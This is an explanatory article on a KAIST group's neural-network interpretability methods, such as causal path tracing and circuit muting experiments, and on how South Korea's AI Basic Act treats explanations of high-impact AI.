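Muting the circuits lowered accuracy the most in every network, although the difference was small in MobileNetV3. In three image models that use the newer transformer design, muting the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.6 to 39.7 percent, while muting random units lowered it only to 72.8 percent.

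These effects are large, but the comparison slightly favours the circuits. Every circuit starts from a unit that is unusually active for the image, and muting very active units is likely to do more harm than muting random ones, whether or not the circuit's connections are right. A stricter test would mute equally active units outside the circuits. The KAIST release overstates the evidence when it says the experiment "directly demonstrated" that a circuit recognises its concept. A drop in the output score shows that the units matter to the prediction, but not that one circuit stands for "flag" and another for "clock".

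In a survey of 33 participants, more than 90 percent called the connections in the circuits appropriate, and 70 percent thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than those of an older method. These results are evidence that people can read the circuits, but they don't show whether the circuits accurately reflect how the network works.

In the most useful demonstration, ResNet-50 had classified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues extracted the circuits from the network's last block, then muted or doubled the units in each one and measured the effect on the score for "schipperke". Muting a circuit associated with soccer balls raised the score, and so did strengthening a circuit associated with schipperkes. The experiment identified parts of the network that pushed towards the wrong answer, whereas an attribution heatmap could have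 shown only which pixels mattered. But it tested only one photograph, and a change that helps with this dog might make the network worse at recognizing real soccer balls.

The method sets negative scores to zero, so it misses connections through which one unit suppresses another, even though a network may well recognise a dog partly by ruling out a ball. It also mutes only one unit at a time. Kwon and colleagues accept that testing combinations would give a fuller picture, but the number of combinations doubles with every added unit.

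### When another path takes over

Removing one part at a time can fail badly, as it does for the furnace alarm with two thermometers. A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and many image models, repeatedly picks out features of its input, processes them and passes them on. 김 (2026), in *KAIST, AI 판단 '경로' 추적 기술 개발...AI 오답 줄이는 기반 마련*, calls this flow of calculation a "path". When a researcher blocks one path, another may compensate, an effect called self-repair. The output then hardly changes, so the researcher may conclude that the blocked path was unimportant.

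Choi's group has developed causal path tracing (CPT) to deal with this. KAIST announced it on 8 December 2026, and the NeurIPS 2026 conference accepted the work. According to 구 (2026), in *“AI는 왜 엉뚱한 답을 할까”…KAIST, ‘판단 경로’ 찾았다*, CPT starts from the model's final output and works backwards towards the input, looking at how paths interact instead of scoring each one separately. It applies two tests:

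- If the software changes the path, does the model's decision change?
- If the software keeps only the path and excludes the influence of all the others, does the decision stay the same?

The alarm shows why both tests are needed. Either thermometer's signal alone passes the second test but fails the first, because the other signal can replace it. Only the two signals together pass both. In 2025, Kwon and colleagues tested whole circuits by removing them but did not run them alone, so their tests resemble the first one.

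Testing every combination of paths in a real model would take far too long. CPT reduces the work by looking for smaller combinations that produce the same decision.

With only the selected paths left, language models kept their original decision in 98.1 percent of cases on average, and image models in 96.4 percent. Both figures were higher than those of the methods the group compared against. They measure agreement with the full model, not accuracy, so if the full model wrongly labels a dog a soccer ball and the selected paths alone also give "soccer ball", that counts as a success. This is the right measure for an explanation, which should reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

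The percentages are more impressive if the paths contain only a small part of the network. Paths that make up 90 percent of a model would preserve most decisions but explain very little. 구 does not give the size of the paths or the names of the models, and reports that CPT needs further testing on larger and more complex models before practical use.

In a further, more persuasive experiment on the image models, the group found paths that were active for a whole category, such as dogs, birds, clothing or vehicles. Disabling one of these paths lowered accuracy mainly for the related objects. An arbitrary set of paths that happened to preserve decisions would probably not have such a selective effect.

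Choi hopes to use the method to find and correct the causes of errors in current models, and to remove unnecessary calculations. Self-repair could make errors harder to correct than to diagnose, because an engineer who disables the path behind a wrong answer may find that a backup path produces the same answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a main circuit and then looks for components that were weak before but have become important. It concludes that an explanation of a self-repairing model must also describe how other components take over when the circuit is damaged. CPT's first test should catch a backup path that produces the same answer for the decision under study, but the backup could still matter for other inputs.

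### Errors in language models

Choi's group has also studied the errors of language models by looking at their answers. In 2023 Cheongwoong Kang and Choi examined how factual recall depends on co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear together in the training text. A model that relies on co-occurrence may give a common pairing instead of the correct one. For example, it might name Toronto as the capital of Canada if "Canada" appears with "Toronto" more often than with "Ottawa" in its training text. The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the study is better evidence of a possible cause of errors than of how often they happen now.

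Choi's research group, the Statistical Artificial Intelligence Lab@KAIST, lists two 2025 studies on how questions to a model are worded. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Bumjin Park, Jinsil Lee and Choi examine how modal verbs such as "must" sway a model's moral judgments. Whether someone has a duty to water a neighbour's plants should depend on what they promised, so a model that infers a duty from the word "must" has misjudged the situation. *When Format Changes Meaning*, by Kang, Jongeun Baek and colleagues, examines inconsistency caused by the format of the text.

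Studies of this kind can show that a word changes the answer, but not where in the network the change happens. CPT could perhaps help locate the change. A researcher could trace the paths for the same moral question with and without "must", then check whether disabling the paths that differ removes the effect.

### Comparison with circuit tracing

AI companies have taken a different approach. Choi's slides present circuit tracing, which Anthropic used in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Anthropic's researchers build a replacement model, in which new components approximate some of the original model's calculations. These components consist of features, which are usually easier to interpret than the original units because each tends to respond to one recognisable thing.

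For one fixed prompt, the researchers add back the imitation's error and freeze the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature affects the others and the answer. Finally, they prune weak connections and group related features into larger nodes so that people can follow the graph.

Choi's circuits and paths are parts of the original network, so they contain no error from imitating it. But they are harder to read, and Kwon and colleagues admit that some of the strong connections they find are difficult to interpret. Circuit tracing gives more readable parts, but its graph describes a substitute for the network, and because it freezes attention, it can't explain why the model connected one word with another. With either approach, researchers have to change something in the original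 model to find out whether the explanation is right.

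## What has Choi said about trustworthy AI and Korean AI law?

In public, Choi has argued for explainability mainly by describing accidents and unfair decisions. The record is mostly slides, which give his examples and conclusions but leave out much of the reasoning that connects them.

### From a fatal crash to customers' rights

In his 2020 talk *Conditions for Trustworthy AI*, Choi asked whether people understand AI systems well enough. His example was an Uber self-driving car that hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in March 2018. He said many complex AI systems hide their internal mechanisms. But he noted on the same slide that the safety driver was watching a TV show. The crash was therefore at least as much a failure of supervision. An explanation on the dashboard wouldn't have helped a driver who wasn't looking, but it would have been more useful to the investigators, who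 had to work out why the car didn't brake.

His other example, COMPAS, fits better. American courts have used this software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Choi compared two defendants. One had attempted a burglary and later committed three drug offences. The other had resisted arrest without violence and committed no further offence, yet COMPAS had rated this person the higher risk. Anyone in that position has an interest in knowing which facts produced the score, since one of them may be wrong.

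Choi also repeated a description of machine learning by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as "Statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". A model can do well on average and still fail badly in a particular case. It can also get the right answer for a bad reason. Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. In one well-known case, a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright notice on the photographs. Attribution exposed the problem, which would not have shown up in tests on more photographs from the same source.

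Choi concluded that interpretable and explainable methods are "necessary for the coexistence of human and AI". The examples show that explanations help people find errors, which is a good reason to want them, but they don't quite show that explanations are necessary. People also live with things they can't explain. For example, doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work.

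By 2022 Choi was putting more weight on law and customers. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Connect AI and Human*, he represented INEEJI as well as KAIST. He again included the Uber crash, but followed it with a table of rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. According to the table, customers have a right to "proper explanations" of AI decisions, and companies that break the law risk fines of up to 4 percent of their global revenue.

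The right is narrower than it looks in the table. Chang Yeo-kyung, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, a South Korean civil society group, described its limits in an interview with 김 (2026), *‘영향받는 자’의 권리*. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had sued over how algorithms scored them and assigned their work. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions helped them only if the decision was fully automated. If a person had played some part, the drivers had to rely on a weaker right of access, which Chang said carried no duty to explain.

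The 2022 talk also contains Choi's clearest argument about trust. He argued that the maker of a conventional product can earn trust with specifications and certificates because the product is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. An AI product acts partly or fully on its own, so Choi proposed earning trust by explaining its decisions. This is a reasonable account of why a factory manager might want explanations, but it is also a sales argument. In other slides, Choi covered venture capital investment in explainable AI and described a KAIST and INEEJI algorithm as one of the most accurate available.

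In the talk, Choi described his group's 2020 finding that compressing a neural network by half can change its attributions, and the method the group developed to preserve them. This is relevant to regulation because a company that has checked a model's explanations may need to check them again after shrinking the model to fit a cheaper device.

### Shared positions and later statements

The center wants users to "appropriately trust" AI, which implies that a good explanation should sometimes lower their trust. Nearly all of Choi's undated statement of this aim matches the published goal of DARPA's explainable AI programme, which David Gunning ran, so the aim is better read as one shared by a research field than as Choi's own.

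Choi's 2020 slides reproduce a comparison from the *Science Robotics* article he wrote with Gunning and others. The comparison shows that the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain. Choi also lists a 2024 paper with 18 co-authors, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, whose subtitle calls it "a manifesto of open challenges". Publishing open challenges amounts to admitting that explainable AI can't yet provide everything a regulator might ask for. Choi is less frank about this in the slides for his general talks.

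His main claim has hardly changed. The Korean abstract of his December 2025 lecture, on the programme published by KAIST (2025), describes explainable AI as an essential element of safe and trustworthy AI systems. The reasons have shifted, though. The abstract mentions military, finance, personnel and self-driving applications, where a failure can seriously harm users and businesses, and it does not mention legal rights. In July 2026 Choi co-organised a workshop with a more open question in its title, *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning: What Counts As Trustworthy?*

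### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's own duty to explain applies only to high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and is used in an area the law lists. In the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), these areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, criminal investigations that use biometric data, hiring, loans, transport, public services and school assessment. The government can add others by decree. Steelmaking is not on the list, so the duty would not normally cover software for a blast furnace.

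Article 34 of the Act sets out the duty. According to the translation in Park (2026), *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, a company that provides high-impact AI must draw up and carry out a plan for explaining:

- the AI's final results, to the extent technically feasible;
- the main criteria that the AI used to reach them;
- the training data, in outline.

The company must also manage risks, protect users, assign people to oversee the system and keep documents proving it has done all this. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, says the company must give a "meaningful explanation". But Article 34 contains no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, so a company could meet the explanation duty with a convincing but wrong heatmap.

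The law requires explanations only as far as they are technically feasible, so the duty depends on the state of research. If nobody can explain a type of model, the company that sells it owes little explanation of its results. The duty grows when a research group publishes a workable method. Companies may then need to buy that method, so firms that sell explanation software have a stake in how the ministry interprets "feasible".

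The science ministry has interpreted the rest of the law narrowly. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, reports that the ministry's guideline covers hiring only when the process is fully automated, and only certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects. The ministry has said that few systems currently qualify, apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which need no human driver within set conditions. But the Act's implementing decree exempts self-driving cars, digital medical products, nuclear facilities and self-navigating ships from some or all of the duties in Article 34 if they comply with the laws for their own sectors. The Act may therefore add little for the kind of car in Choi's favourite example.

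The ministry also decided who owes an explanation to whom. The Act protects "users", and the ministry counts a hospital or an employer that buys an AI system as a user. Park illustrates the result with software for hiring:

| Who | Under the EU's AI Act | Under the ministry's reading of the Korean Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that develops the software | Has duties | Has duties |
| Company that resells it | Has lighter duties | Has duties |
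| Employer that uses it | Has duties | Is protected as a user |
| Job applicant | Is protected | Is not protected as a user |

The main exception is an assessment of the system's effects on people's basic rights, which Article 35 only requires companies to "endeavor" to carry out.

Enforcement is light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars), a small sum for a large bank. 김 and 오마르 (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, mention fines for failing to disclose the use of AI, failing to appoint a local representative and disobeying an order to correct a violation. A company without an explanation plan would therefore probably receive an order first and a fine only if it ignored the order. The ministry also announced a one-year grace period, during which it investigates only serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses. On that timetable,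 normal enforcement begins in late January 2027.

No public statement by Choi about the AI Basic Act has turned up. Park writes that Korean computer scientists have generally paid little attention to the burdens the Act may impose, and names Alice Oh as the notable exception.

### Adviser, researcher and seller

Choi advises the government on AI while leading government-funded research and running a company that sells explainable AI. When he joined the National AI Strategy Committee in November 2025, he became the leader of its Manufacturing AI Task Force. He is also an associate member of the National Academy of Engineering of Korea, a professional distinction rather than a government post.

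The committee reports to the president and approves the national AI plan. When it recommends a change in the law, the relevant ministries must prepare a plan to carry it out. 김 and 오마르 add that its subcommittees review the government's AI budget, which rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion in 2026.

A policy that encourages factories to adopt AI could bring INEEJI customers, though this doesn't make Choi's advice wrong. The Act covers conflicts of interest in general terms, and the official list of its articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) includes one on excluding committee members from a matter and on their recusal. Such rules are easier to apply to a decision about a single company than to advice on manufacturing as a whole, which could help both INEEJI and its competitors.

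The committee began its second term in September 2026. *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차* (박, 2026) reports that the committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, promised results that citizens would notice, for example in the handling of complaints and taxes. It is unclear whether Choi stayed on.

### When an explanation misleads

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known argument against relying on post-hoc explanations. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin pointed out that if an explanation matched a black-box model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reader usually can't tell which. For decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment, Rudin wants models that people can understand from the start.

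Rudin also disputes the idea that readable models must be less accurate. She cites a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicted new arrests about as well as the commercial software COMPAS. If that holds for other decisions of this kind, Choi's COMPAS example supports replacing the black box rather than explaining it.

The supposed trade-off between accuracy and transparency also matters politically, because companies can use it to argue against a duty to explain. Chang recalled a Google representative saying at a 2019 conference in Seoul that anyone who wanted an accurate cancer diagnosis tool had to give up transparency. Choi used the same tension to argue for more research on explanation.

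Rudin's evidence is strongest for data that already comes in meaningful columns, such as a defendant's age or a borrower's income. Readable models for photographs and speech exist, including some from Rudin's own group, but they are harder to build. Post-hoc explanations can also be less reliable and still help engineers find faults. An engineer can treat an explanation as a lead and test it by changing the model, as Choi's group does with causal path tracing. A false lead wastes some of the engineer's time, but someone refused a loan for a false reason may lose a home and has no way to run that test.

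The Korean Act does little to encourage lenders to use readable models. A bank that uses a scorecard can state exactly how many points an applicant lost for each missed payment, while one that uses a complicated neural network can say that such a precise explanation isn't technically feasible. Article 34 doesn't require the second bank to show that a readable model would have performed worse.

### Paperwork or performance

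ITIF objects to the cost of the Act and doubts that it will make companies more accountable. It criticises the law's "blunt regulatory triggers" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). 김 and 오마르 argue that Articles 33 to 35 require companies to assess themselves, write documents and report risks, whether or not this makes their systems better. They propose that each ministry set measurable goals for AI in its own sector. The Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science would then design tests of whether systems meet them.

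This is convincing for a self-driving car, since a company could write an excellent explanation plan for a car that fails to stop for pedestrians. Park makes a similar distinction, arguing that systems that affect safety should come with safety standards, test procedures and records of incidents, while systems that affect people's rights should disclose how they reach decisions. Choi doesn't make this distinction in his talks. He illustrates explainability with attribution maps for NVIDIA's self-driving software, although the public would learn more from crash tests.

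Performance tests are less useful to someone a bank has turned down. A model that is right for 95 percent of applicants may still have refused this one because of a mistake in the records. Only an explanation of the particular decision can reveal such a mistake, so the line Choi borrowed about individually unreliable systems is a good answer to ITIF here.

Paperwork can also make a company accountable, because regulators need records to judge what it did. Chang gave the example of Iruda, a Korean chatbot launched in December 2020, whose developer had trained it on private messages. When the data-protection regulator asked how many of the people in the data were under 14, the developer said it didn't know and kept no record.

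ITIF published its criticism in September 2025, before the ministry finished the decree and guidelines. The ministry has since excluded so many systems that the burden on most companies is probably smaller than ITIF feared.

### The patient and the job applicant

Chang thinks the Act requires too little. In January 2026, shortly before the Act took effect, Chang called the exemption for organisations that use AI its biggest problem. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is a user, so a patient misdiagnosed by the system can't demand an explanation from the hospital under the Act. Chang described a similar case in hiring. When asked why it had rejected an applicant, a public institution replied that another company had supplied the software and that the software had given the applicant a B.

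Chang wants people in this position to have the right to know that an organisation is using AI on them, to hear the reasons for the result and challenge it, and to refuse. The right to know comes first because people don't ask for an explanation from a system they have never heard of. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, another interview with Chang, notes that people are often less aware of the AI systems operating out of sight in hiring, welfare and finance.

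Choi's own account of trust also leaves out patients and job applicants. In his 2022 talk, the company that makes an AI product gives explanations to the customer who buys it, which would be the hospital or the employer. He may only have been speaking loosely to a business audience, since the European law he was summarising protects anyone whose data a company processes.

The ministry can reply that the developer knows the model best, and that a duty on every business using AI would affect every industry. A hospital can also require explanations in its contract with the supplier, but it has little reason to do so on a patient's behalf if no law requires it to pass them on. Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has filled part of this gap by letting people request an explanation of a fully automated decision. That could help an applicant rejected by software alone,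 but not a patient whose doctor looked at the AI's result and agreed with it.

The National AI Strategy Committee has called for amendments to the Act in Item 34 of its AI Action Plan. The amendments are meant to correct the law's structural flaws, according to Park, who led the group whose draft was a prototype for the item. Park wants the amended law to distinguish clearly between the companies that develop AI, those that resell it and the organisations that use it on other people.
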